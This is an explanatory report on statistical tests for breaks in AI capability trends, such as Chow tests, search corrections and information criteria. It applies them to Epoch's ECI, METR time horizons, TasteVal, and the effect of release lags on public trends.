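Scores scatter around a trend line because some models are unusually strong or weak for their date and benchmarks measure ability imperfectly. When several new models land above an old trend, a forecaster has to judge whether progress has sped up or those models happen to be unusually strong. Statisticians have tests for this, but they developed most of them for economic data with many more observations than an AI series usually has.

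### The Chow test

The usual starting point is the Chow test, which compares one straight line through the whole series with two separate lines, one before a chosen date and one after.

Take ten invented models, with three months between releases:

| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 100 | 104 | 103 | 107 | 106 | 110 | 115 | 117 | 123 | 125 |

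Suppose developers changed their training recipes between models 5 and 6, and a forecaster wants to know whether the trend changed at that point. A single line through all ten models rises by 2.8 points per release. Separate lines rise by 1.5 points per release over the first five models and 3.8 over the last five. To measure how badly a line fits, the forecaster squares each model's vertical distance from it and adds the squares. The total is 37.9 for the single line and 11.1 for the two lines together.

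Two lines always fit at least as well as one because they have more constants to adjust. The Chow statistic compares the improvement with the scatter that remains:

F = [(S₁ − S₂) / k] / [S₂ / (n − 2k)]

S₁ and S₂ are the totals for one line and two lines, n is the number of models, and k is the number of constants in each line (two, a level and a slope). The numerator is (37.9 − 11.1)/2 = 13.4, the denominator is 11.1/6 = 1.85, and F is 7.2. If the trend had not changed and the scatter followed a bell curve, F would exceed 5.1 only 5% of the time and 7.2 about 2.5% of the time. By the usual 5% standard, the forecaster would conclude that the trend changed.

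That conclusion depends on the scatter being equally large before and after the break, and on each model's departure from the line being independent of the others. Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, shows that the assumption that the scatter follows a bell curve matters less in long series, but only if there are many observations on both sides of the break. Independence is doubtful for AI models. Three releases built on one strong base model may all sit above the trend for the same reason, so they provide less evidence of a new trend than three unrelated models would.

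A large F statistic also doesn't show whether the break was a level shift or a slope change, since both make a single line fit badly.

### The cost of searching for the date

Often nobody knows the date of a possible break in advance, so researchers try every date and keep the one with the largest F. For the invented series, with at least three models on each side, the search gives:

| Last model before the break | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
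|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 2.9 | 10.0 | 7.2 | 6.7 | 2.7 |

The best date is now after model 4. For a date chosen in advance, an F of 10.0 would arise by chance only 1.2% of the time. But the search tested five dates. If the five tests were independent, at least one would pass the 5% threshold 23% of the time in a series with no break. The tests share most of their data, so the real figure is lower, but still above 5%.

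A supremum test corrects for this by setting a threshold for the largest F in the whole search. In the standard tables for long series and two constants, the 5% threshold roughly doubles, from 3.0 to 5.9. Those tables don't strictly apply to a trend line through ten models. Multiplying the chance for a single date by the number of dates is a cruder correction, but it always works. That gives about 6% for the invented series, which is an upper limit because the tests overlap. The true chance lies between 1.2% and 6%, so the evidence for a break is much closer to the 5% cutoff than it first appeared.

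Simulation can give a more exact answer than the tables. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare suggest bootstrapping the statistic instead. The researcher generates thousands of artificial series with one unbroken trend and realistic scatter, runs the full search on each, and counts how often the largest F is at least as high as the one from the real data.

Researchers also have to exclude dates near the ends of the series, where one of the lines would have too few points. The manual for *estat sbsingle*, a command in the statistics program Stata, cites a recommendation to exclude 15% of the sample at each end. With ten models, that could leave only two on one side, and a line always fits two points perfectly. AI researchers therefore have to exclude a larger share, so they can't test for a break at the last release or two, where forecasters most want to find one.

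The artificial series must also contain the trend. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) measured how much of the variation in four benchmarks a single common factor explains, and tested whether that share changed as more models arrived. It used a CUSUM test, which adds up each value's deviation from the average and looks for a large excursion in the running total. The test put a break in early 2024, and only 0.4% of 10,000 random reorderings of the series produced an excursion as large. The paper warns that comparing with reordered series can mistake a gradual trend for a structural break. For example, if ten values lie on a sloping straight line, shuffling them produces an excursion as large as the original only 0.8% of the time, so the test would report a highly significant break in a series that has none.

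### Information criteria

An information criterion, such as the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), scores each curve by its fit and adds a penalty for every constant it uses. For straight lines it can be written as

BIC = n × ln(S/n) + p × ln(n)

S is the sum of squares, p is the number of constants, and the preferred fit has the lowest value. For the invented series, the two lines that break after model 4 score 10 points lower than the single line, which looks decisive.

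With so few models, however, the penalty is too weak to prevent false alarms. For ten models, BIC prefers two lines whenever F is above about 1.8. Chance alone produces an F that high 25% of the time, even at a single date chosen in advance. Counting the break date as a fifth constant raises the threshold to 3.0 and lowers the false alarm rate to 13%, but searching for the break date raises that rate again.

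Hansen's *Averaging Estimators for Regressions with a Possible Structural Break* shows that the right penalty for a possible break is nonstandard and depends on quantities the researcher doesn't know. He derives an approximation and recommends averaging the estimates with and without a break, using weights that depend on the largest F. A forecaster with a borderline series like the invented one could then give some weight to both trends.

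### Placebo dates

Another check is to run the same test on placebo dates, when nothing important happened. If the breaks at those dates are as large as the break at the date of interest, that break could be noise too.

*Coupled-NeuralHP* (Rafe and Das, 2026) looked for changes in trend in AI patents and in public interest in AI, measured by Google searches for 20 terms. For each month of 2022, it compared separate models of the 12 months before and the 12 months after with a single model of the whole period. Four of the months contained milestones (the releases of the image generators DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion, the White House's AI Bill of Rights, and the launch of ChatGPT), and the other eight served as placebos.

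February, a placebo month, scored highest, at 0.358. April 2022, the month of DALL-E 2, came second at 0.130, although the text states that no milestone ranked in the top three. ChatGPT's month ranked 11th of 12. The milestones averaged −2.09 and the placebos −2.26, and a negative score means that splitting the period made the predictions worse overall. A researcher who had tested only April 2022 could have reported a break at DALL-E 2, but the evidence would have been weak because a placebo month scored higher.

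The study is weaker evidence that ChatGPT changed nothing. The patent office usually publishes applications about 18 months after filing, so most of those that developers filed in response to ChatGPT would have appeared after the window closed. Neighbouring months also make poor placebos for each other because their windows cover almost the same period. With only 12 candidates, a milestone had a one in twelve chance of ranking first by luck, so even a first-place rank would not have met the 5% standard. A different diagnostic, which measured how far the model's estimated links shifted, was highest for ChatGPT's month.

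### How soon could an acceleration be noticed?

Ho and colleagues tested how quickly their method, which underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), would detect faster progress. They used synthetic data with a known acceleration built in.

Ho and colleagues simulated models whose ability rose at the real trend's rate of about 0.55 units a year until a set date, such as the start of 2027, and then several times faster. They added random scatter to each model's ability and made benchmarks harder at a constant rate throughout. A typical simulation had 600 models over ten years and 30 benchmarks, and each model took a random quarter of the benchmarks. The researchers discarded scores near 0% or 100%, then estimated the models' abilities from the remaining scores alone, as they would with real data. They then fitted a line with one bend to the leading models, letting the program choose the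 date of the bend. They counted an acceleration as detected if the ratio of the slope after the bend to the slope before it exceeded a threshold.

With moderate scatter, the method detected a doubling in the speed of progress within two to three months. This is plausible because three months after progress doubles, ability is 0.14 units above the old trend, nearly three times the paper's example scatter of 0.05.

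Scatter had the largest effect on detection time. Increasing it eightfold, from half the baseline level to four times the baseline, made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. The mathematics of fitting a line suggests a similar figure. If models arrive at a steady rate, the uncertainty in the slope shrinks with the length of the observation period to the power 3/2, because a longer period contains more models and spreads them further apart. Eight times the scatter should therefore take about four times as long to overcome.

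Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter of them did. The size of the acceleration had little effect, even though a larger one should be easier to detect.

The method's main weakness is its high rate of false alarms. In synthetic data with no acceleration, it still detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% of the time depending on the scatter and the length of the observation period. If progress accelerated in 10 of 100 periods and the method detected all 10, it would also raise about 34 false alarms in the other 90, so fewer than a quarter of its alarms would be correct.

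One likely reason is that the detection rule uses only the ratio of the slopes and ignores their uncertainty. A steep line through three recent models counts as much as an equally steep line through thirty. On real data the ratio was 1.95, just below the threshold of 2 set by Ho and colleagues. But the rule raises so many false alarms that it hardly matters which side of the threshold a result falls on. They recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate, and suggest that more principled statistical methods could reduce the errors.

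### A break in research skill

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides a better-controlled search for a break in a trend. The benchmark measures how well AI models choose machine-learning experiments and learn from the results. The model under test only proposes experiments, while a second model, the same in every run, writes and runs the code. Each run can use up to 40 hours on one graphics processor.

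The main measure, the compute multiplier, compares how much computing time a model and the best human expert need to reach the same score. A model with a multiplier of 2 needs half as much computing time as the expert. The multiplier rose from 0.03 for GPT-4 to 2.30 for Anthropic's Opus 5.5.

Jaffe and Sherburn took the logarithm of the multiplier and ran a Chow test at every release date that left at least three models on each side. The F statistic peaked at 26.5 on 11 December 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2. They then ran the same search on 3,000 artificial series, each made by adding reshuffled residuals to the single trend line. Fewer than one in a thousand produced an F that large. The multiplier doubled every 14 months before the break and every 3 months after it (95% range 1.7 to 5.0 months).

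They repeated the search with each model's ECI score in place of its release date. If research skill had sped up only because AI models in general were improving faster, this second chart should have shown no break. The trend broke at GPT-5.2 again (F = 14.5, p = 0.003). The multiplier doubled every 15.7 ECI points before the break and every 4.6 after it. On this measure, research skill began to improve faster both over time and relative to general ability.

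The evidence for a break is stronger than the evidence for its date. When Jaffe and Sherburn resampled the tasks and runs, the break fell at GPT-5.2 in 48% of the samples and at GPT-5.4 in 20%, with most of the rest at other nearby releases, so crediting the change to something specific about GPT-5.2 is risky. The break also appeared in most of their other checks, including one that measured every model directly against the human experts instead of through a chain of reference models. The evidence for it was weakest when they excluded the two newest models, though 82% of the samples still showed a break.

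The one-in-a-thousand figure may still be too low. All the models in the fitted trend come from OpenAI or Anthropic, and their deviations from it are unlikely to be independent. If several successive models from one company share a training recipe that suits these tasks, the artificial series will understate how often such a run occurs by chance.

### Few frontier models

The TasteVal trend contains only six models from before GPT-5.2, spread over about two and a half years, so the 95% range for the earlier doubling time is very wide, from 6.6 to 54 months. Jaffe and Sherburn can be fairly confident that progress became faster, but much less confident about how many times faster.

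Data on record-setting models is usually scarce. Hundreds of models may have benchmark scores, but only a few set a new record each year. Including weaker models gives a statistical test more data, but they may follow a different trend from the record-setting ones.

With few models, very different curves can also fit the same data. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fitted METR's time horizons with a model that treats base models and reasoning as separate sources of progress. It compared three curves by how closely they matched the data used to fit them, because there were too few models to do much else. An S-shaped curve matched best, and it implied that progress would soon level off unless there was another breakthrough as large as reasoning. As with the curves for RL, a close fit to past data is weak evidence that a forecast is right. METR's estimate for Claude Opus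 4.6 was about five times its estimate for GPT-5 six months earlier, with no sign of levelling off.

### The choice of scale

Testing for a break in a straight line makes sense only if the unbroken trend would be straight on the chosen scale. If a time horizon doubles exactly with every release, from 1 minute to 512 minutes over ten models, the trend is perfectly straight on a logarithmic scale and there is no break to detect. On a scale of minutes, however, the search used earlier gives an F of 74 for a break after the seventh model.

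A logarithmic scale is natural for time horizons because a constant doubling time is a reasonable description of steady progress. Most measures of ability have no obvious scale. Any transformation that keeps the models in the same order gives another possible scale and can turn a straight trend into a curve. A smooth transformation can't create a sharp corner at one date, but with ten or twenty models a gentle curve and a sharp corner may be impossible to tell apart.

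TasteVal shows how much searching for a break date can affect a significance test. Besides the compute multiplier, Jaffe and Sherburn calculated a performance multiplier from the same runs, which compares a model's final score with the expert's regardless of how quickly the model reached it. This measure doubled every 14.6 months, with no significant break. Its largest F statistic was 7.2, also at GPT-5.2. If the trend had not changed, an F that high at a date chosen in advance would normally have a chance below 1%, but Jaffe and Sherburn put the chance at 12% after allowing for the search across dates.

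The two measures diverge because a given rise in the performance multiplier came to correspond to a larger rise in the compute multiplier. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the performance multiplier rose 2.4-fold and the compute multiplier fourfold. From GPT-5.2 to Opus 5.5, the performance multiplier rose only 1.6-fold, but the compute multiplier rose eightfold. A likely explanation is that the experts' own progress slows towards the end of a run, so matching their final score a little more easily can save many hours. Steady gains in the quality of results could therefore produce an abrupt acceleration in time saved as models approach expert level.

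Neither measure is wrong. The compute multiplier is the right one for forecasting how much computing time AI researchers could save, and the break matters for that forecast. But the break doesn't show that every aspect of research skill accelerated, and a result of 12% doesn't prove that the quality of results did not accelerate.

### More frequent releases

A record can only stay flat or rise, which makes the slope of a capability trend sensitive to how often developers release models.

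Suppose the capability developers can achieve rises by 10 points a year. With one release a year, the best available model is on average half a year out of date, or 5 points behind. With monthly releases, it is only about 0.4 points behind. Switching from yearly to monthly releases therefore produces a one-time gain of 4.6 points on the chart. If that gain is spread over one year, this level shift could easily be mistaken for a new slope, because progress looks almost 50% faster although the underlying rate hasn't changed.

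Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compares eight candidate curves and uses BIC to choose the breakpoint in one of them. It draws a straight line between successive records, which removes most of the distortion caused by holding each record flat until the next. But this also turns a handful of models into hundreds of daily values, which an ordinary significance test would wrongly count as independent evidence.

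Tracking only the best model creates a second effect, which interpolation doesn't remove. Suppose models released at about the same time differ by chance, with a standard deviation of 3 points. The best of two will be about 1.7 points above their average, and the best of eight about 4.3 points above it. Going from two releases to eight therefore raises the record by about 2.6 points, even if the average model is no better. Fitting the trend to all models from the leading developers, including those that set no record, helps to separate this effect from real progress. That fit still leaves out unreleased models, and it dates the others by their release, which may come long after training ended.

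## Did progress speed up when reasoning models arrived in 2024?

The best measured performance of AI models has risen roughly twice as fast since 2024 as before, at least in programming and mathematics. Both the ECI and METR's time horizon show the change, although they measure difficulty in different ways. It is less clear exactly when the change began, which new method caused it, and how long it will last.

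### The bend in the Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI looked for a change in how fast the top ECI score rose, using 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. Only 17 of them set a new record. Epoch fitted two connected straight lines to those 17 scores and tried 5,000 dates for the point where the lines meet. The best fit placed that point at 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points per year before that date and 15.5 points per year after it.

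The bent line scores 47.0 on the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), where lower is better, and a single straight line scores 50.4. Epoch translates this difference into odds of about 5.7 to 1 in favor of the bent line. When Epoch randomly resampled the data and refitted both lines, the bent line had the lower BIC about 80% of the time. In the middle 90% of samples, the later slope was between 1.3 and 3.1 times the earlier one.

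The evidence from before the bend is limited. Only six of the 17 records come from that period, and four of those date from December 2021 to March 2022. The other two are GPT-4, from March 2023, and Claude 3 Opus, from February 2024, which scored almost the same. The earlier slope is therefore an average of a rapid rise up to GPT-4 and a year with hardly any progress. The date of the bend is also uncertain, with a 90% interval from 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024.

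That whole interval falls before 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. This doesn't rule out reasoning models as the cause of the speed-up, because Epoch's lines have to meet and so can't show a sudden jump. If the record jumped in September and then rose faster, the closest fit without a jump would bend some months earlier.

Epoch's 17 scores are consistent with this explanation. Two separate lines, split at the September release, rise by 8.3 and 13.5 points a year, with a jump of 4.7 points between them. They fit the scores slightly better than a line that bends in April, with a squared error of 133 compared with 138. The ECI records alone can't show whether the trend bent in April or jumped in September.

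Epoch AI later fitted separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models, using data from 1 September 2026. The record for reasoning models rose by 14 points a year, and the record for non-reasoning models rose by 6. The non-reasoning rate is lower than the 8.3 above partly because this analysis begins with GPT-4, leaving out the rapid rise before it. The two lines cross in early February 2024 when extended backwards, which again suggests why a fit without a jump would put the bend well before the first reasoning model.

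### METR's doubling times

METR's time horizons show a similar speed-up. In January 2026, METR published these doubling times, in days, for its original tasks and for the expanded suite called Time Horizon 1.1:

| Models included | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 | 196 |
| 2023 onwards | 165 | 131 |
| 2024 onwards | 109 | 89 |

A doubling time of 196 days means 3.6-fold growth a year, while 89 days means 17-fold. The top figure for the new suite still uses the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, because METR didn't retest those models.

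METR suggested in its original 2025 report that growth might have sped up in 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, points out that only six models supported the idea then. Later models kept up the faster pace. They are stronger evidence than the original fit because they were released after METR had suggested the change.

Some of the speed-up in the right-hand column comes from the new tasks. They lowered METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 55% and 11%. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, which changes the measured trend. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and estimated how long people would take on the rest.

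A trend that begins in 2024 also looks especially steep because it starts just after a slow year. On the new suite, GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes in March 2023, and GPT-4o, first released in May 2024, had a horizon of only about 5 minutes. The horizon then doubled six times to reach 320 minutes with Opus 4.5 in November 2025, or once every 93 days. Measured from GPT-4 instead, it doubled every 151 days on average.

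The scale may also exaggerate the speed-up. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, and the leading models' horizons crossed much of that range during 2024. But this can't be the whole explanation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet already had a horizon of an hour in February 2025, and from there to Opus 4.5 the horizon doubled every 113 days, still much faster than every 196 days. The ECI, which doesn't use human completion times, also shows a speed-up.

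In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake that had made growth look faster than it was. Its fitting program included a penalty that made every model's success curve too shallow, which tended to lower the 50% horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones. The correction reduced recent estimates by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell from about 14.5 hours to 12, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

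A 20% cut is only about a third of a doubling. Applying it to Opus 4.5 would lengthen the doubling time above from 93 days to 99. The overall doubling times also hardly changed. Poleg, who charts METR's later results, puts them at about 188 days for all years and 129 days since 2023.

METR describes other reasonable choices that would lower the newest estimates. Using different success curves reduces recent 50% horizons by up to 35%. Leaving out METR's public tasks cuts the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model did well on a few machine-learning problems among them. But even halving the latest horizon removes only one doubling, which would not erase the speed-up since 2024, though it might erase an apparent speed-up over a few months.

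### Four measures and eight curves

Epoch's April 2026 study, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, is the most thorough test of the 2024 speed-up. Epoch AI used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. It fitted eight curves to each:

| Curve | Formula | Assumption about progress |
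|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | Constant rate |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | Reasoning models have their own level and slope |
| Piecewise line | One line, or two that meet | At most one change of rate |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Very gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Steady acceleration |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p | Acceleration set by the power p |
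| Exponential | a + b e^(ct) | Rate grows in proportion to itself |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Runs to infinity at date t₀ |

Because the time horizon is already on a logarithmic scale, the exponential curve there means that the doubling time itself keeps shrinking.

Epoch prepared the data in four ways to see how much the choice of models mattered. One version used only models that set a record on release. Another used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set records. The other two turned the records into daily values, one by holding each record flat until the next and the other by drawing a straight line between records.

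Epoch judged the curves by how well they predicted later results, using expanding-window cross-validation. It fitted each curve to the data up to a certain date, measured the error over the next six months, a period it had chosen in advance, then added one observation and repeated the process. A curve that bends to follow random scatter does badly on this test. Epoch also checked whether dropping single observations, or a tenth of the daily data, changed which curve came first.

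Fitting separate trends to reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions across the ECI, the time horizon and mathematics. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Epoch's main conclusions held for all four ways of preparing the data.

But on each measure, several of the accelerating curves did nearly as well. Epoch therefore concludes that progress sped up but can't say precisely how fast it is now. The choice of curve matters for forecasting because the reasoning split implies a constant rate from now on, while an exponential or hyperbolic curve implies a rate that keeps rising.

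Fitting a separate trend to reasoning models also took some hindsight. The tests on time horizons began with data up to January 2024, and those on the ECI with data up to June 2024, when no reasoning models existed. A forecaster at either date couldn't have known that they would need a separate trend line. The study therefore supports the claim that the two groups followed different trends more strongly than the claim that anyone could have predicted the change.

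The exception was WeirdML V2, where a single straight line predicted scores best, with no sign of acceleration. Epoch offers two explanations. One is that developers haven't focused their recent RL on working under the benchmark's limits, which give a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. The other is that progress may have sped up, but the change is hard to detect because the series includes only about a year of models from before the reasoning era.

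If the first explanation is right, the speed-up may be limited to the kinds of work developers train models to do. Running more models from 2022 and 2023 on WeirdML would help show whether that explanation is right, although developers have withdrawn some of them.

Epoch also warns that the three measures that sped up are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers and RL is easiest to apply. They may be poor evidence of progress elsewhere. In its November 2026 update, METR tested models on some tasks that depend more on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Those results show that current models are weak at such work, but measuring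 how fast they are improving would require results from several generations of models on the same tasks.

### The case for a plateau

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, a preprint from February 2026, argues that METR's data fit a very different story. It took the 15 record-setting models in METR's original data and fitted an S-shaped curve to their horizons in minutes:

horizon = γ × σ(δ₁ × release date + δ₂)

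The curve was steepest on 6 June 2025, so growth had already begun to slow. An S-curve of this kind levels off at twice its height at the steepest point. METR's estimates around that date were 91 minutes for o3, released in April, and 110 minutes for Grok 4, released in July, so the implied ceiling is a little over three hours.

This curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. But the comparison favours the S-curve, because its fit minimised that error, while METR minimised errors in the logarithm of the horizon. The squared error in minutes depends mostly on the strongest models. A 10% error on the best model's 162-minute horizon adds about 260 to the sum of squares, while a tenfold error on GPT-2's horizon of a few seconds adds less than 1. The preprint acknowledges that the comparison isn't fair.

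METR rejects S-curves because it has seen no sign of growth slowing. The early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so small differences in the early data can lead to very different estimates of the ceiling.

Measured time horizons soon exceeded the ceiling. METR had already estimated 289 minutes (4.8 hours) for Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025, but that model isn't among the preprint's 15. GPT-5.2 then reached 5.9 hours, and Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours after the correction. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours, the most that METR's tasks could reliably measure.

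Those later figures come from the new suite, on which GPT-5's horizon is about 1.5 times as long as on the old one. On that scale, the ceiling would be about five hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that the estimate for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. But the interval's lower end is about equal to the adjusted ceiling, and the central estimate is more than twice that ceiling.

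The preprint's second model, which separates base models from reasoning, is harder to dismiss. It multiplies the two abilities:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Base ability and reasoning ability both follow S-curves over time, and the reasoning term is zero for models that don't reason. The fitted base curve is steepest on 21 November 2024 and the fitted reasoning curve on 6 June 2026. On this account, reasoning became the main source of progress as gains from larger pretraining runs shrank, and progress from reasoning will also level off unless there is another breakthrough.

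The preprint also proves more generally that when the effects of several technologies multiply together and the technologies take off one after another, overall ability can keep growing roughly exponentially until the last one levels off. A steady trend therefore doesn't need a single steady cause, and anyone who extends it is partly assuming that the next breakthrough will arrive in time to sustain it.

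Horizons from early 2026 can show whether the forecast level is right but not whether the plateau is, because this model stays close to METR's seven-month trend until about 3 July 2026. Continuing that trend from the best AI model in the data, at 162 minutes, gives about six hours by early July, or nine on the new suite's scale. METR's central estimate for Opus 4.6 was already higher than that in February, so both forecasts were probably too low.

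METR later extended its suite with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the results, and Newsroom America reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially in November 2026. This is evidence against a plateau soon after July, though it covers only a few months. The steep fall in OpenAI's pretraining losses during 2026 also counts against the idea that base models were nearing their limits by late 2024. Defenders of the model could reply that better pretraining was the new breakthrough it allowed for, but then forecasters using the model would have had no warning of what happened.

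The speed-up may be real but temporary. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that horizons would go back to doubling every seven months in 2026 or 2027, once developers could no longer scale up RL cheaply, much as Ord argues. Two years at the faster pace would still leave horizons about ten times longer than under the old trend.

One commenter on the post saw signs of this in METR's 80% horizons, which hardly changed after GPT-4, rose quickly until o3, and then seemed to return to their earlier slope at a higher level. That would be a one-time jump rather than a lasting change in the rate of progress. The ECI doesn't show this pattern, since Epoch AI's line for reasoning models kept rising by about 14 points a year until June 2026. METR's November result doesn't settle the question, because growth would also be exponential if horizons doubled every seven months.

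### What caused the speed-up?

Epoch connects the speed-up with reasoning models, but within the same few months developers used more RL, models began to write out long reasoning, and testers allowed much more compute per answer. These changes are almost impossible to separate in the trend data because models that have one usually have the others.

Epoch AI classifies reasoning models partly by release date. For simplicity, it counts every model released after GPT-4.5, which came out in February 2025, as a reasoning model. That includes some models that answer without long reasoning, such as Moonshot's Kimi K2 Instruct. Kimi K2 Instruct scored 140.6 in July 2025, three points above GPT-4.5.

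Models without long reasoning had also begun to improve faster before then. The best ECI score among them rose by only 0.3 points between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, then by 11 points over the next year, with GPT-4.5. Their average gain of 6 points a year doesn't show this change. Part of the speedup may be other developers catching up, since GPT-4 was well ahead of its rivals when it came out. But long written reasoning can't be the direct cause of gains in models that don't use it.

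Reinforcement learning (RL) could explain the gains. A developer can use RL to improve a model's programming without teaching it to reason at length, and some observers suspected that Anthropic had done so with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024. Better data and larger pretraining runs could also explain the gains. Developers published too little about these models for outsiders to tell what caused them.

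The evidence is better that inference compute contributed to the jump when reasoning models appeared, since longer answers accounted for most of the gain in Ord's comparison of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its likely predecessor. But a single increase in answer length would raise the level of the trend, not its slope. To keep the slope steeper, developers would have to keep increasing inference compute or find further gains elsewhere. Some record-setting models, such as OpenAI's Pro versions, did use more compute per answer. In Epoch's data, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7, compared with 158.7 for the standard GPT-5.5. However, leaving OpenAI's Pro versions out of the trend line for reasoning models lowers its slope only from 14.2 to about 13.2 points a year. The standard models may also have used more compute per answer over time, so this one-point drop is a lower limit on the effect of increasing inference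 compute.

To separate the causes, a developer would need to give base models from before and after 2024 the same RL and test them all with the same range of answer lengths. If the older models nearly matched the newer ones, RL and longer answers would explain most of the speed-up, but if they stayed far behind, better pretraining would explain more of it. No developer has published such a test on its leading models.

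## What happens to a trend when the strongest models are not released?

The ECI and METR's time horizons mostly cover models that developers have let outsiders test, and both trends date each model by its release. A model that a developer finishes in January and releases in July therefore enters the trend in July. The time in between is the release lag. If this lag changes, a public trend can speed up or slow down even when developers are improving their models at a steady rate.

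### How release lag bends a trend

Suppose the best model that any developer has trained improves by g points a year. On a date t, outsiders can test only models that developers finished by t − L, where L is the lag in years. So:

best public score at t = best trained model's score at t − L

measured slope = g × (1 − yearly change in L)

Suppose the strongest models improve by 15 points a year, and the delay before their release grows from three months to nine over one year. The public sees only six months' worth of new models in that year, so the public record rises by 7.5 points instead of 15.

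The table below continues this invented case for a second year. The lag stays at nine months for the first half of that year, and then developers release the models they had held back.

| Month | Release lag | Best trained model | Best public model | Public gain over six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 months | 150.0 | 146.25 | – |
| 6 | 6 months | 157.5 | 150.0 | 3.75 |
| 12 | 9 months | 165.0 | 153.75 | 3.75 |
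| 18 | 9 months | 172.5 | 161.25 | 7.5 |
| 24 | 3 months | 180.0 | 176.25 | 15 |

From month 12 to month 18 the lag is long but constant, so the public record rises at the true rate of 7.5 points per half-year, but from a lower level. Over the last six months it rises at twice the true rate. A forecaster who saw only the public scores would conclude that progress had halved, recovered and then doubled. If developers instead released the whole backlog on one day, the record would jump by 7.5 points and look like a level shift.

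A growing release lag distorts long series much less. If the lag grows from three months to nine months over three years instead of one, the measured slope is still 12.5 points a year. The distortion is worst over periods of a year or less, the sort people argue about when they ask whether progress has just sped up.

The public record also depends on which leading developer releases soonest. If two companies have equally capable models and only one holds back its best, the record is hardly affected, because the other company still releases models that are just as strong. The trend changes when all the leading developers take longer to release their models, or when the one furthest ahead does.

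### From staged release to internal use

OpenAI withheld a model over fears of misuse as early as February 2019, when it announced GPT-2 but kept back the full version, with 1.5 billion parameters. As The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* recounts, OpenAI then released progressively larger versions, and released the full model nine months after the announcement. Few developers copied this approach, and the usual practice became to test a model, add safeguards and then release it.

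The lag under that practice was shorter but still lasted months. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later, in March 2023. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, wrote that the company had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months earlier. If he meant the version released in June 2024, its lag was two to five months. A falling lag could therefore explain a little of the speed-up that Epoch dates to 2024, though two models from different companies are weak evidence.

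Competition gave developers a reason to release quickly, and frequent small releases keep the public record of AI capabilities close to what developers have. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had been urging staff to keep up with Google. Malay Mail's *OpenAI beefs up GPT models in AI race with Google* (2025) reports that Fidji Simo, another OpenAI executive, confirmed that the company had issued a "red alert" about Google but denied that this had sped up its releases. Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025) describes that year's advances as incremental but very large in total, and hard for most users to notice.

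A model's "release" could refer to several dates. An opinion piece in TIME reported that OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024, with scores that included about 72% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults. The public got the model only in April 2025, so a trend dated by announcement puts o3 four months earlier than one dated by release. Release dates also differ by country. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* collected 375 releases by four American companies between 2018 and 2026, and found that the companies had sometimes released models late in the EU and UK or not at all.

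In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and published its benchmark scores, but gave access only to the partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity programme whose partners include Apple, Google and Microsoft. R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* lists 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, and 97.6% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, compared with 42.3% for Opus 4.6. R&D World suspects that a shortage of computing capacity also influenced the decision to restrict the model. A chart of public models cannot show whether a model was withheld for safety or because of a chip shortage.

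METR's series includes Mythos Preview because METR had access to an early version for a limited time in March 2026. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* gives a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours for the model's time horizon. Epoch, by contrast, gives an ECI only to models with enough public benchmark coverage, according to its *Open models lag closed models by 4 months*. The two trends can therefore cover different models, and some of the difference between them may come from which models each organization could access.

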